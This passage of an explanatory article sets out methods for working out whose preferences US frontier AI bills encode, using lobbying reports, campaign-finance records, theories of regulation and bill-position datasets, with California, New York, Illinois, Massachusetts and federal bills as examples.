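# Methods for telling whose preferences an AI bill encodes

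## How AI bills are written and what it means to attribute one

Since 2024, state and federal lawmakers in the United States have drafted a series of bills on frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models and the few companies that train them. Safety advocates, the companies, their competitors and the lawmakers have all tried to shape the wording. People who dislike a bill often say that one of these parties wrote it, calling it the work of alarmed activists or a gift to the largest laboratories. Researchers can test many of these causal claims against public evidence, including lobbying filings, campaign-finance records, committee files, successive drafts and the companies' own letters.

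Attributing a provision of a bill means making a reasoned judgement about which party's preferences it reflects and stating how strong the evidence is. A provision is one operative rule, such as a deadline for reporting an accident or an exemption for small firms.

### From idea to law

Many bills start outside the legislature. Lawmakers handle hundreds of subjects with small staffs, so companies, trade groups and advocacy groups bring them problems, and often proposed wording. A stakeholder draft is a text that such a group writes in legislative form and gives to lawmakers. If the group means it for introduction in many legislatures, it is a model bill. Groups also recommend policies without writing bill language. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a list of duties for the largest developers and recommended it to legislators at every level of government, according to *Toward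 a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

A legislator then takes up the idea. In California the legislator is called the bill's "author", and the "sponsor" is the outside organisation that proposed the bill. In Congress, New York and Illinois, the "sponsor" is the legislator, so a reader who assumes the wrong usage can confuse the legislator with an outside organisation.

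Few legislators draft their own bills. Most send an outline or someone else's draft to nonpartisan lawyers, such as those in California's Office of Legislative Counsel, the offices of the same name in each chamber of Congress, and New York's Bill Drafting Commission. These lawyers fit the request into the existing code, add standard definitions and enforcement clauses, and keep their dealings with the legislator confidential. Their work makes it harder to trace influence from a bill's wording, because it removes an outside author's phrasing from passages that author inspired and puts identical stock phrases into bills whose authors never spoke to one another.

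The bill goes next to a committee, whose members hear witnesses, collect letters of support and opposition, and vote on amendments. In California, a bill that costs the state money must also pass the appropriations committees, which vote on expensive bills in batches and can demand changes with little public explanation. The full chamber may amend the text again before voting, and the other chamber then repeats the process. If the two pass different texts, either one accepts the other's version or a conference committee of members from both negotiates a common one, usually in private.

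Finally, the governor signs or vetoes the bill, often after months of bargaining by staff. New York has a further step, the chapter amendment. The legislature passes a bill, often in June, and may not send it to the governor until the end of the year. Meanwhile, the governor's lawyers negotiate changes with the bill's sponsors. If they agree, the governor signs the bill as passed, and the legislature enacts the changes as a separate bill early in the next session. Companies must then obey a different text from the one members debated, and no hearing covers the negotiations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's frontier AI law under such an agreement.

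A Massachusetts bill went through most of these stages in one month of 2026. Governor Maura Healey's economic development bill contained no AI safeguards, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026). Neither did the version the House passed by 148 to 2 on 8 July, according to *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* (Mendelsohn, 2026). On 16 July the Senate's budget committee sent its own redraft to the floor, with a chapter on frontier AI. A week later senators adopted Amendment 471, printed as *Senate No. 3224* (Massachusetts Senate, 2026), which would require large developers to hire independent evaluators. Senator Rush offered the amendment, although Senator Barry Finegold sponsored the AI chapter. The member who files an amendment may not be the person who thought of it.

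### The bills

California's SB 1047 (2024), from Senator Scott Wiener, would have placed duties on developers, providers of computing power and auditors, and required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. Wiener's lighter successor bill, SB 53, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it is in force.

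New York's RAISE Act (Responsible AI Safety and Education) has a similar structure and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The legislature passed it in June 2025 and Hochul signed it that December.

Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, is modeled on the California and New York laws, as Dougherty (2026) reported in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*. The act adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026.

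The Massachusetts proposal would go further than all three laws. Besides a yearly audit of whether a company follows the rules, it would require outside evaluators to judge the dangers of the models at least every 120 days and publish their findings. The state could not use those findings to halt development. Donnie Fowler, who runs OpenAI's state policy work, told Ryan that the Illinois audit resembles an annual car inspection, while the Massachusetts evaluations would be like taking the engine apart and putting it back together. Mendelsohn reports that the bill was still in conference on 3 December 2026. *Lower your expectations* (Lisinski, 2026) reports that the bill expires if it does not reach the governor by 5 January 2027, and that the House majority leader, Michael Moran, doubts the legislature will finish everything in negotiation.

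Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026 as a 269-page discussion draft, a text that sponsors circulate for comment before introducing it. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would set safety duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It would also bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop models. Preemption is the term for a federal rule that stops states from making or enforcing their own.

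Obernolte and Representative Scott Franklin drew a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), from that draft and introduced it on 23 July, with Trahan among the cosponsors. The bill would scale duties to a developer's size and set national standards for audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). House committees cleared eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

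### Why the provision is the unit

A legislator's vote on a whole bill is weak evidence of their view on any one rule in it. The Massachusetts package authorises $575.4 million in borrowing. According to the Massachusetts Senate's *Economic Development Bill* (2026), senators also used it to ban cryptocurrency kiosks, let towns bring back happy hour and set up a working group on a future soccer tournament. A senator's vote on the package therefore doesn't show what they think of AI evaluators.

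An interest group may also support one part of a bill and oppose another. Brendan Steinhauser, who heads the safety group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the Great American AI Act's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed its preemption clause. The question of whether the draft reflects safety groups' preferences therefore has no single answer, though it has a fairly clear one for the preemption clause. Legislators may also add or remove provisions as a bill moves toward passage. CSIS found that the legislature added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it before final passage.

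Even a single amendment can serve several interests. Amendment 471 lets a developer forbid evaluators from copying documents or taking notes away, the kind of protection a regulated company would ask for. It also directs the attorney general to find money for new organisations that want to become evaluators, which would please people who plan to found one. It is not clear from the text whether either group asked for the provision that favours it.

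Attributing a bill provision by provision can mislead, because lawmakers trade one provision for another. A company might accept audits in return for preemption, and a legislator who wanted only the audits might vote for both. An analyst who studied only the audit rule would then wrongly conclude that the company had lost. When two provisions enter or leave a text together, it is safer to treat them as a possible bargain and attribute them jointly.

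### Liking a provision and causing it

Influence means a change in the text that would not have happened without a party's action. It is much harder to establish than approval. Anthropic and safety groups support the AI language in the Massachusetts bill while OpenAI and Google oppose it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, which summarised reporting from September 2026. Anthropic has called the proposal "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". That shows what Anthropic favours, or at least what it wants people to think it favours, but support for the bill does not show that Anthropic or the safety groups proposed the evaluators. Similarly, OpenAI has urged other states to follow the Illinois law, but that is not evidence that OpenAI wrote it.

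A party can like a rule it did nothing to bring about. Lawmakers may have reached the same view independently, or the company may already do what the rule requires. It may also have decided that a mild law now will prevent a harsher one later. A company can also win an amendment that softens a bill and continue to oppose the bill, so its public position doesn't reveal its influence on the text.

Influence can also leave no record. A senator who expects a veto may drop a clause before anyone objects, and the company that would have objected gets its way without sending a letter. Every method that relies on documents will miss this, so a lack of recorded lobbying on a provision is weak evidence that nobody influenced it.

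### Three economic theories of regulation

Scholars have long suspected that regulated companies write their own rules. The best-known version of this argument is *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) by the Chicago economist George Stigler. Stigler argued that industries demand regulation because the state can give them things the market cannot, namely subsidies, barriers against new competitors, restraints on substitute products and fixed prices. Politicians supply it in return for votes and money. A small industry can outbid the public because each firm has a great deal at stake, while each voter loses too little to bother learning about the rule. This outcome is called regulatory capture.

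Stigler tested the idea on state weight limits for trucks in the 1930s, when railways wanted trucks kept small. Limits were looser where farmers owned many trucks, and also where rail hauls were long, so that trucks threatened the railways less. Pritzker drew on the everyday version of the theory when he signed the Illinois bill and said that many in Washington were "captive to special interests". Stigler's approach tends to infer the cause of a rule from who benefits, which is a weakness when studying AI bills because a group can like a bill without having caused it. Stigler accepted that some regulation plainly burdens the industry it covers, but treated such cases as exceptions.

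Bruce Yandle, an economist who had worked in federal agencies, argued in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) that regulation lasts when one group of supporters supplies a public reason and another has a private stake that keeps it working on the details. The title comes from laws that closed liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported them on moral grounds, and bootleggers gained because the laws removed their legal competition for a day. Politicians can please both groups while mentioning only the public reason.

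Anthropic's alliance with safety groups in Massachusetts looks like a "bootleggers and Baptists" coalition, in which one party supports a rule for financial gain and the other on moral grounds. The resemblance proves little, since a company may also share the moral concern. Advocates can also have a financial stake. The Massachusetts rule would create steady paid work for evaluation organisations, and a group that planned to do that work would have a financial interest in the rule as well as a moral argument for it.

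*Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), by Steven Salop and David Scheffman, explains how a company can profit from a rule that costs it money. Suppose a dominant firm sells *q* units at price *p* and average cost *c*. A new rule raises its average cost by Δ*c*. The rule also raises its competitors' costs, and because they now supply less, the price the firm can charge rises by Δ*p*. If the firm's output stays the same, its profit changes by *q*(Δ*p* − Δ*c*), which is a gain whenever the price rises by more than the firm's own cost. This can happen without any competitor going out of business. So a company that complains a rule is expensive may still benefit from it, but the benefit needs a source, such as higher prices. The argument needs care when applied to AI companies, because the federal draft's heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in revenue, and a rule that exempts small competitors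 does not directly raise their costs.

### Four explanations for a provision

The theories, along with the possibility that lawmakers mean what they say, give four explanations to test against each provision. The provision may address a safety risk. It may be moat-building, meaning that it costs an incumbent's rivals or would-be rivals more than it costs the incumbent. Companies should then disagree about it. It may be burden-reducing, meaning that it lightens the duties on regulated companies without putting their rivals at a disadvantage, and then companies should agree on it. Or it may reflect lawmakers' own aims, such as a signature achievement, local jobs, or more authority for the state. Those aims should appear in the same lawmakers' bills and speeches from before the lobbying began.

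One provision can fit several explanations, and the Massachusetts evaluation rule arguably fits all four. It targets a stated danger, since evaluators must assess each type of catastrophic risk, including any that grows because models can automate AI research. If Anthropic already pays for comparable reviews and OpenAI and Google do not, the rule would also cost those two more, and a moat would produce the split among the companies. Some of its clauses make compliance easier for every developer, for example by letting a company divide the work among several evaluators. Finegold has also said that the state can keep its people safe and be "a globally competitive powerhouse", and the same package sets aside $75 million for AI development in Massachusetts.

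## What lobbying reports and campaign-finance records show

Lobbying reports are the easiest evidence to find on who tried to shape a federal bill. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, organisations that lobby Congress or senior federal officials must register and file a quarterly report on Form LD-2, which anyone can read online. The reports show which companies lobbied on AI, roughly what each spent and often which bills it followed, but almost never what a company wanted in a bill. On their own, they therefore support only weak attributions.

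### Reading an LD-2

Anthropic's *Lobbying Report* (2026) for April to June is useful because it covers the weeks in which Obernolte and Trahan released their federal draft. The form names the registrant (the organisation that files) and the client (whoever the lobbying is for), and Anthropic is both. An outside lobbying firm files its own report, naming itself as registrant and the company that hired it as client. The firm reports its income from that client, while a company with its own lobbyists reports its total lobbying expenses. The law requires only good-faith estimates of these amounts, rounded to the nearest $10,000.

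The filer completes a separate block for each subject area, chosen from a list of official codes. Anthropic used seven codes, covering the computer industry, science, defence, health, consumer safety, energy and labour. In each block the filer describes the specific issues, selects the chambers of Congress and agencies it contacted, and names the lobbyists who worked on that area.

Anthropic listed 25 entries under the computer industry. Nine are broad headings, such as "Matters related to Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards". The others include the annual defence bill, the federal budget, and bills on chip exports, children's safety online, military AI and job losses. Anthropic repeated all 25 entries under science, so a researcher who counts lines would count the same work twice. Seven people lobbied for Anthropic and contacted both chambers of Congress, the White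 House, and the Commerce and Treasury departments.

Filers must also list any senior federal post that a new lobbyist held in the previous 20 years. These entries can be easy to misread. LegiList, a site that republishes the federal data, shows the history of one lobbyist in Anthropic's filings as beginning "DepCOS RepTran(Jan25Jan26)". This almost certainly refers to Derek Tran of California, who entered the House in January 2025, but it could be mistaken for Lori Trahan, co-author of the federal draft.

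The Great American AI Act does not appear by name in Anthropic's report, although its sponsors released it on 4 June. It had no bill number then, but that does not fully explain the omission, because Anthropic listed the AI National Security Safeguards Act without a number. The report does not show whether the company did no lobbying on the draft or included that work under its broad heading for AI legislation. The FRONTIER Act arrived on 23 July, so the reports due in October were the first that could list it by number.

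Even when a filer names a bill, the form has no field for whether the filer supports it, how much the filer spent on it, what wording the filer asked for, or which members and staff its lobbyists met. An entry of "U.S. Senate" could refer to one junior aide or fifty senators. A company that writes a stakeholder draft for a meeting must include the cost in its reported total but does not have to attach the draft.

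The Secretary of the Senate and Clerk of the House ask for more detail than filers usually give. Their *Lobbying Disclosure Act Guidance* (2025) says that a bill number alone is inadequate, because a client may care about only a few provisions of a long bill. In the model entry, a lobbyist working on one part of a spending bill lists the bill, the title within it and the provisions that interested the client. AI companies' reports would be much stronger evidence for attributing provisions if they followed this model. Anthropic's entry for the Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act reads "matters related to Artificial Intelligence", which adds nothing to the bill's name. The guidance does not have the force of law, and only the US Attorney in Washington can enforce the Lobbying Disclosure Act.

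### Influence that nobody has to report

A person counts as a lobbyist for a client only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least 20 percent of their time for that client over three months on lobbying. An organisation that employs such a person must register if it spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. An outside firm must register for any client that pays it more than $3,500.

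These tests leave gaps in disclosure. The Secretary and Clerk give the example of a law firm with two lawyers working for one client. One spends 15 percent of her time for the client on lobbying and talks to officials. The other spends 25 percent on lobbying but never contacts an official. Neither is a lobbyist under the act, so the firm need not register, however much the client pays. A chief executive who visits a few senators each year is not a lobbyist either. If the company has registered for other reasons, it must include the cost of the visits in the lobbying total it reports, but it does not list the executive on the form.

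The act exempts testimony to committees, written answers to an official's request for specific information, and discussion within many federal advisory committees. Advice on strategy and public relations can also go unreported. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* reports that TurbineOne, a defence AI company, works with the lobbying firm Forbes Tate Partners on its AI messaging. Forbes Tate has not registered to lobby for TurbineOne, so the fees go undisclosed.

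Lobbying through a trade association can also conceal which companies want a provision. The filings list the association as the client, and it must name a member company only if that member pays more than $5,000 towards the lobbying in a quarter and also helps to direct it. A company that pays its dues and passes its priorities to the association's staff can go unnamed. This matters for AI bills because an association may ask for a clause that only some of its members want.

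### What the states ask for

The frontier AI laws now in force are state laws, and federal reports are a poor guide to the lobbying behind them. Companies that use the Lobbying Disclosure Act's own accounting method, Method A, count only federal lobbying. Companies that instead choose a method from the tax code must also include state lobbying and campaigns to mobilise the public, so two companies' totals may cover different activities. Anthropic used Method A in early 2026, so its federal total should exclude its work in Sacramento, Albany and Boston.

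Disclosure rules vary by state. In California, organisations that employ lobbyists file every quarter, listing the bills they lobbied on and the total they paid. They don't have to state a position, so an opponent of SB 53 and one of its sponsors would fill in the form the same way. New York lobbyists file every two months and their clients twice a year. Both name the offices they lobbied, which federal filers do not. But while the legislature was considering the RAISE Act in 2025, they did not have to say whether they supported or opposed it.

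Colorado, Iowa and Massachusetts require lobbyists to disclose their positions on bills. Colorado lobbyists must report whether they are supporting, opposing, amending or monitoring a bill. Iowa lobbyists declare themselves for, against or undecided. Massachusetts lobbyists list each bill they worked on and their position, if they have one. For Congress and the other states, researchers have to infer positions from other documents, and some now use language models to do it.

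A stated position covers a whole bill, so it may not show which provisions a company supports. A company could support the Massachusetts package for its borrowing and still dislike the evaluators. Massachusetts lobbyists report twice a year, and their reports for July to December are due by 15 January 2027, ten days after the bill expires. The full public record of positions on Amendment 471 will therefore come too late to affect the outcome.

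### Collecting a company's filings

Since the end of July 2026, one federal site has combined the separate House and Senate searches for lobbying reports, according to State and Federal Communications' *New U.S. Federal Website Launches for LDA Report Searches* (2026). Researchers can also download the reports in bulk through a programming interface. To collect an AI company's filings, they need to search for its name as registrant, which finds the reports it files itself, and as client, which also finds those filed by its outside lobbying firms.

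Adding lobbying firms' reported income to companies' own reported spending counts some fees twice, because a company must include what it pays outside firms in its own total. In LegiList's *Federal Lobbying Disclosure Data*, firms reported $2.81 billion in fees for 2025 and organisations lobbying for themselves reported $3.34 billion. These add up to $6.15 billion, but the site puts total spending at $5.33 billion because it takes the larger of the two figures for each organisation.

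Counting both an original report and its amendment causes a similar error. Anthropic first reported $910,000 for the second quarter of 2025, then amended the figure to $920,000. Its total for the year is $3.13 million using only the amended report, but wrongly counting both gives $4.04 million. Companies may also file under several legal names. Bloomberg Government had to combine three Google entities and two OpenAI ones.

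The blogger cainhillier, in *Feeling the Elephant*, examined a typical lobbying report from an outside firm. Microsoft paid West Front Strategies $60,000 in the last quarter of 2024. The firm's three lobbyists listed artificial intelligence, cloud computing, supply chains, privacy, government surveillance and Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, in a single entry. Elsewhere in the report they listed antitrust policy and two patent bills.

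The entry shows that Microsoft paid people to lobby Congress on AI, among other things, in late 2024. The $60,000 might have gone almost entirely to lobbying on patents, and the entry doesn't show whether any conversations about AI concerned catastrophic risk or government purchases of software. An analyst could treat the report as a reason to look for letters or testimony from Microsoft, but could not use it to attribute a clause in a bill to the company.

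### What the totals add up to

Issue One, a nonprofit that campaigns against the influence of money in politics, compiles company totals from the federal reports. Its 2025 figures for Meta and OpenAI appear in Particle.news' *Report Finds Big Tech Spent Record $71 Million on Lobbying in 2025*, and its figure for Alphabet, Google's parent company, appears in Raw Story. Tech Oversight (2026), another advocacy group, published figures for January to March 2026. Issue One's *Lobbying Disclosures Reveal Big Tech Spends More Than $230,000 per Day* (2026) covers April to June. Nvidia's 2025 figure comes from *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*, and Anthropic's first two figures come from its filings on LegiList.

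| Company | 2025 | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | $26.29m | $7.1m | nearly $6m |
| Alphabet (Google) | $16.62m | $4.1m | $5.3m |
| Nvidia | $4.9m | $1.3m | $1.25m |
| Anthropic | $3.13m | $1.56m | $1.97m |
| OpenAI | just under $3m | $1.0m | $1.2m |

Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other Big Tech firm, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*, from the news division of the Project On Government Oversight (POGO). POGO calculated that this was 23 percent more than in the second quarter, which implies about $6.1 million for that quarter. Issue One's figures for the same three companies add up to only $4.4 million. POGO must have counted differently,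 perhaps by including outside firms' reports, so its third-quarter figure can't be compared directly with Issue One's numbers.

Google's lobbying totals also vary by source. For the second quarter of 2026, Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) reports $3.57 million for Google, while Issue One reports $5.3 million for Alphabet. Part of the difference may come from Alphabet's other businesses, such as the self-driving car company Waymo. Anyone comparing companies or quarters should take every figure from the same source.

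Even correct spending totals are weak evidence about a particular clause, because companies lobby on so much else. Nvidia's spending rose from $640,000 in 2024 to $4.9 million in 2025 while it was pressing for permission to sell advanced chips to China. Anthropic's record lobbying spending in the first quarter of 2026 coincided with its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). In the second quarter, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on the company, which took its models offline. Anthropic's rising totals therefore don't show that it was putting more effort into safety bills, because it also had urgent, unrelated reasons to lobby.

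Lobbying spending can also stay flat while the legislation changes. Meta spent $5.8 million in the third quarter of 2025, according to Axios' *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025), and $5.9 million a year later. In between, lawmakers published the Great American AI Act and introduced the FRONTIER Act. Meta may have moved its lobbyists from one subject to another without changing its total spending.

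Dividing a company's total lobbying spending by the number of issues it reports doesn't show how much it spent on each. Anthropic's second-quarter spending averages about $79,000 for each of its 25 computer-industry entries, but one meeting may have covered ten of them, and another entry may have taken a month's work. Researchers also can't always assume that a lobbyist serves only one side. Issue One counted 324 lobbyists working for six large technology companies in the second quarter, and 31 of them came from firms that represented two or more of the six. OpenAI and Anthropic, both among the six, disagree about the Massachusetts evaluators.

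### Counting AI lobbyists by keyword

Many reports on AI lobbying count people instead of dollars. The consumer group Public Citizen found that 3,570 federal lobbyists, 26 percent of the total, worked on AI issues in 2025, as Moore (2026) reported in *AI Boom on K Street*. The number had risen 168 percent since 2022. Researchers produce such counts by searching lobbying reports for terms such as "artificial intelligence" or "data center" and counting every lobbyist listed beside them.

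Counting lobbyists by keyword treats one who spent the quarter on frontier safety the same as one who mentioned AI in the last line of a long list. It also exaggerates growth, because companies across industries began to describe existing work as AI work after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. A hospital group that had lobbied for years on medical software could add "AI in health care" to its report, and its lobbyist would be counted as a new AI lobbyist while having the same meetings as before. Keenan Austin Reed, who runs the lobbying firm Alpine Group, told Bloomberg Government that "Every client has AI embedded now." Some of the increase is surely real, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia had no federal lobbyists four years ago, but keyword counts cannot show how much.

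Dollar totals for AI lobbying can also include unrelated work. Bloomberg Government put lobbying firms' income from AI work at almost $130 million in 2025, using search terms that included "robotics", "smart glasses", "big data" and "internet of things". Firms do not break down their income by issue, so the figure includes fees for other work, as its journalists acknowledge. By that method, Microsoft's $60,000 payment to West Front Strategies counts in full, even though it also covered lobbying on patents. The figure excludes the spending that companies report on their own lobbying.

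Searches on narrower subjects need even more care. When cainhillier searched for lobbying on federal preemption of state AI laws, nearly all the earlier results concerned banks and other financial institutions, because preemption became a prominent AI issue only in mid-2025. A search for "safety" returned bills to protect children from harmful content as well as work on the risks of AI itself. Keyword searches can also miss AI lobbying, since Moore notes that many organisations probably reported it under phrases such as "energy infrastructure".

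Counts of AI lobbyists also disagree. Moore's article gives a tally from House records in which the number grew from 1,672 at the end of 2022 to 6,110 in 2025. That is far above the other 2025 count of 3,570, so the larger number presumably counts some people more than once, perhaps once for each client. Searching for a frontier AI bill's number and title, removing duplicates, and reading each entry is a more reliable way to follow the bill, and will produce a much shorter list.

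### Election money

Lobbying reports leave out most political spending. For federal elections, the main source is the Federal Election Commission, where political committees report their donors and payments. A company may not give its own money to a candidate for Congress, but it can set up a political action committee (PAC) that collects voluntary gifts from employees and passes them on. Anthropic registered one, AnthroPAC, in April 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026). Each employee may give AnthroPAC up to $5,000 a year. Registered lobbyists and their employers also report their political contributions twice a year on Form LD-203, so a researcher can connect a lobbyist to gifts to a bill's sponsor.

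Far more money goes through super PACs, which can accept unlimited sums from companies and individuals if they do not coordinate their spending with candidates. Super PACs must name their donors, but some nonprofits that spend on elections can keep most of their donors private.

Leading the Future, a super PAC that backs candidates who want lighter regulation, planned to spend $125 million in 2026. Its largest donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna. Meta-backed super PACs had announced plans to spend $65 million, according to Moore. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February to Public First, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safety rules (Bloomberg Government, *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety*, 2026). It gave another $20 million in late July (Earle, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations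 in Congress*, New York Post, 2026).

The names on these records need interpreting. Brockman's gifts are personal, so treating them as OpenAI's policy requires further evidence. Bloomberg Government describes Public First as an advocacy group, while Earle calls the recipient, Public First Action, a super PAC. The distinction determines whether the group must disclose its other donors. If the group does not publish them, Anthropic's announcement of its gift reveals only one source of the group's money.

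Lobbying and campaign-finance records show AI companies spending on both sides of the regulation debate, though much more money backs lighter regulation. Anthropic has outspent OpenAI on federal lobbying in 2026, and it gave $40 million to a group that wants more oversight. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI therefore overstated the imbalance when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation, no accountability." Because AI companies are paying to defeat each other, a combined total for "the AI industry" cannot show whose preferences a bill encodes.

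Election money reveals little about a bill's wording, as the contest over Alex Bores shows. Bores, a New York Assembly member, sponsored the RAISE Act and ran for Congress in 2026. Leading the Future spent money against him, and Public First Action gave $3 million to a PAC that supported him. Bores lost to another Assembly member, Micah Lasher. Anthropic made both of its $20 million gifts after Governor Hochul had signed the RAISE Act, so they cannot explain any provision in it. The effect of the spending against Bores is harder to judge, because a threat to spend can influence lawmakers before anyone spends money. To test for that influence, a researcher would have to compare the timing of the threat with the changes to the act.

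The advertisements are no more informative. Most of the ads that Leading the Future had run by February 2026 did not mention AI, according to Moore, so a win by a candidate the group supported does not show what voters wanted from an incident-reporting rule.

Donations are still useful evidence of revealed preference, meaning what a party's choices show it wants. A $20 million gift costs more than a press release, so it is better evidence that Anthropic wants candidates who support safety rules to win, but it does not show why. James Andrew Lewis, a former US diplomat, told Earle that companies benefit from regulation "because it hinders your competitors." Anthropic would make the same gift whether it was worried about catastrophic risk or about its rivals.

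### Trips, grants and fellowships

Companies and trade groups may also pay for congressional staff to travel. House staff need Ethics Committee approval for a privately funded trip and must file a public report afterwards. The sponsor must provide an agenda. These reports name individual aides, which lobbying reports do not.

In May 2026 the ITI Institute, the nonprofit arm of a technology trade association, flew a dozen congressional aides to Austin for three days. They met executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell and other companies, as Shaw (2026) reported in *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants*. The guests included senior lawyers for the House subcommittee that oversees AI, and aides to two leaders of the House Democrats' AI task force. Four days after they returned, Obernolte and Trahan released the Great American AI Act. The trade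 association praised the draft and its preemption of state laws.

The dates weaken the claim that the trip shaped the draft, even though they look suspicious. Staff could hardly have written a 269-page bill in four days, so most of the text must have existed before anyone flew to Austin. The aides that Shaw singles out also didn't work in Obernolte's or Trahan's own offices. The trip is better evidence of access than of influence on the draft. If it affected any text, it more likely affected later versions, such as the FRONTIER Act, or amendments in the subcommittee whose lawyers attended. To show this, a researcher would need to find a clause that the hosts had asked for and that appeared after May.

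Safety groups deserve the same scrutiny as companies, but their money is harder to follow through lobbying reports. Public Citizen found that companies and their trade associations made up 91 of the 100 organisations with the most AI lobbyists in 2025. A safety group may spend little on lobbying and still have great influence by supplying the text of a bill. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, for example, was one of the official sponsors of California's SB 1047.

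The best records of who funds such groups are tax returns and the funders' own announcements. American nonprofits file a yearly return, Form 990, which lists the larger grants they make to other organisations. They can usually withhold their donors' names, so a researcher has to search funders' returns for grants to the group. The returns often appear a year or more after a grant is made, so most grants made in 2026 are not yet visible in them. Some funders publish sooner. Coefficient Giving, for example, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy, has an online database of its grants. Its main funders are the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, and its grants have supported the Center for AI Safety, the charity associated with the Action Fund.

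A grant to a safety group shows that the funder wanted the group to exist or to do certain work, but seldom that the funder asked for legislation. US tax law largely prevents private foundations from earmarking money for lobbying, so their grants usually pay for research or general costs. A funder may also choose groups that already agree with it. Such a group would have asked for the same provision without the money, though perhaps with fewer staff to press for it.

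Some outside funders pay for fellowships in congressional offices, where bills are drafted. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, another Open Philanthropy grantee, has paid for technology specialists to work in these offices. In 2023 Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia supported AI fellows whom the American Association for the Advancement of Science placed in the Senate. Because fellows work for the office, they may help to write a bill without making a lobbying contact. Researchers should find out which fellows worked for a bill's sponsors and when, then check whether the clauses that appeared during those months resemble the funder's published recommendations. If the legislator had proposed the same clauses before the fellow arrived, the fellowship probably did not cause them.

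Funders can have commercial interests as well. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Moskovitz both invested in Anthropic in 2021, and both have given large sums to AI safety work. If a group that either man funds supports the same clause as Anthropic, an analyst should not treat the two endorsements as fully independent. A shared funder does not prove coordination, though, and the two men may have invested in Anthropic because they already cared about safety.

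## Working out who supports and who opposes a bill

Federal lobbying reports show who worked on a bill but rarely which side they took. To find out, analysts use bill positions, which are organizations' stances on a particular version of a bill (support, oppose, seek amendment or monitor). Researchers can collect the positions that many organizations state in letters, testimony or state filings. They have also begun using machine learning to estimate the positions of organizations that haven't stated one. These estimates are much less reliable for a single bill than the size of the datasets suggests.

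### Collecting stated positions

Staff at MapLight, a nonprofit that follows money in politics, searched company websites, press releases and government records for groups that had come out for or against bills in Congress. Lorenz, Furnas and Crosson (2020), in *Large-N Bill Positions Data from MapLight.org*, reported that the resulting collection has about 130,000 positions from between 2005 and 2018. They cautioned that MapLight's research process affects what the data cover. If the collection lists no opponents for a bill, MapLight's staff may not have looked for any. The collection also ends years before Congress took up frontier AI.

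*CHORUS* (Hall, Basseches and colleagues, 2024) contains about 13 million positions from 17 state legislatures, some dating from 1997. Eight of these states (Colorado, Iowa, Massachusetts, Montana, Nebraska, New Jersey, Rhode Island and Wisconsin) publish the positions that lobbyists report. In eleven states, including two of those eight, the data come from positions that witnesses gave to committees, mostly as recorded by legislative staff.

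Lobbyists report neutral positions much more often than witnesses do. Lobbyists in Iowa did so 67 percent of the time and those in Massachusetts 44 percent, compared with less than 1 percent for witnesses in Illinois. Hall and colleagues suggest that groups prefer to negotiate over wording in private, and that some record a neutral position to hide their real view. A "neutral" entry from a Massachusetts lobbyist may therefore come from a company that is bargaining hard over one clause.

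The total of 13 million is also less impressive than it sounds because testimony in Arizona and Illinois accounts for about two thirds of it, and in most states the most common witnesses are individuals speaking for themselves. One Illinois bill drew nearly 90,000 testimony positions.

CHORUS does not cover California or New York, and its data stop before the first frontier AI bills. Its numerical coding also counts "support with amendments" as support, which would hide the difference between a company that supports an AI bill as written and one asking for changes.

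In California, the best record is the analysis that committee staff write before a hearing. They summarise the bill, quote the main arguments on each side, and usually end the analysis with a list of organisations that have registered support or opposition.

### Estimating positions from lobbying reports

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Interest Group Positions on Legislation*, tried to recover the missing positions for Congress as a whole, using every lobbying report from 2009 to 2022. They took the field in which filers describe the specific issues they worked on, split it into lines, and kept the lines that cited a House or Senate bill by number. This gave them about 1.4 million pairs of a bill and a line. They then kept only lines containing at least one of 25 keywords that might signal a position, such as "endorse", "defeat", "modify" or "watch".

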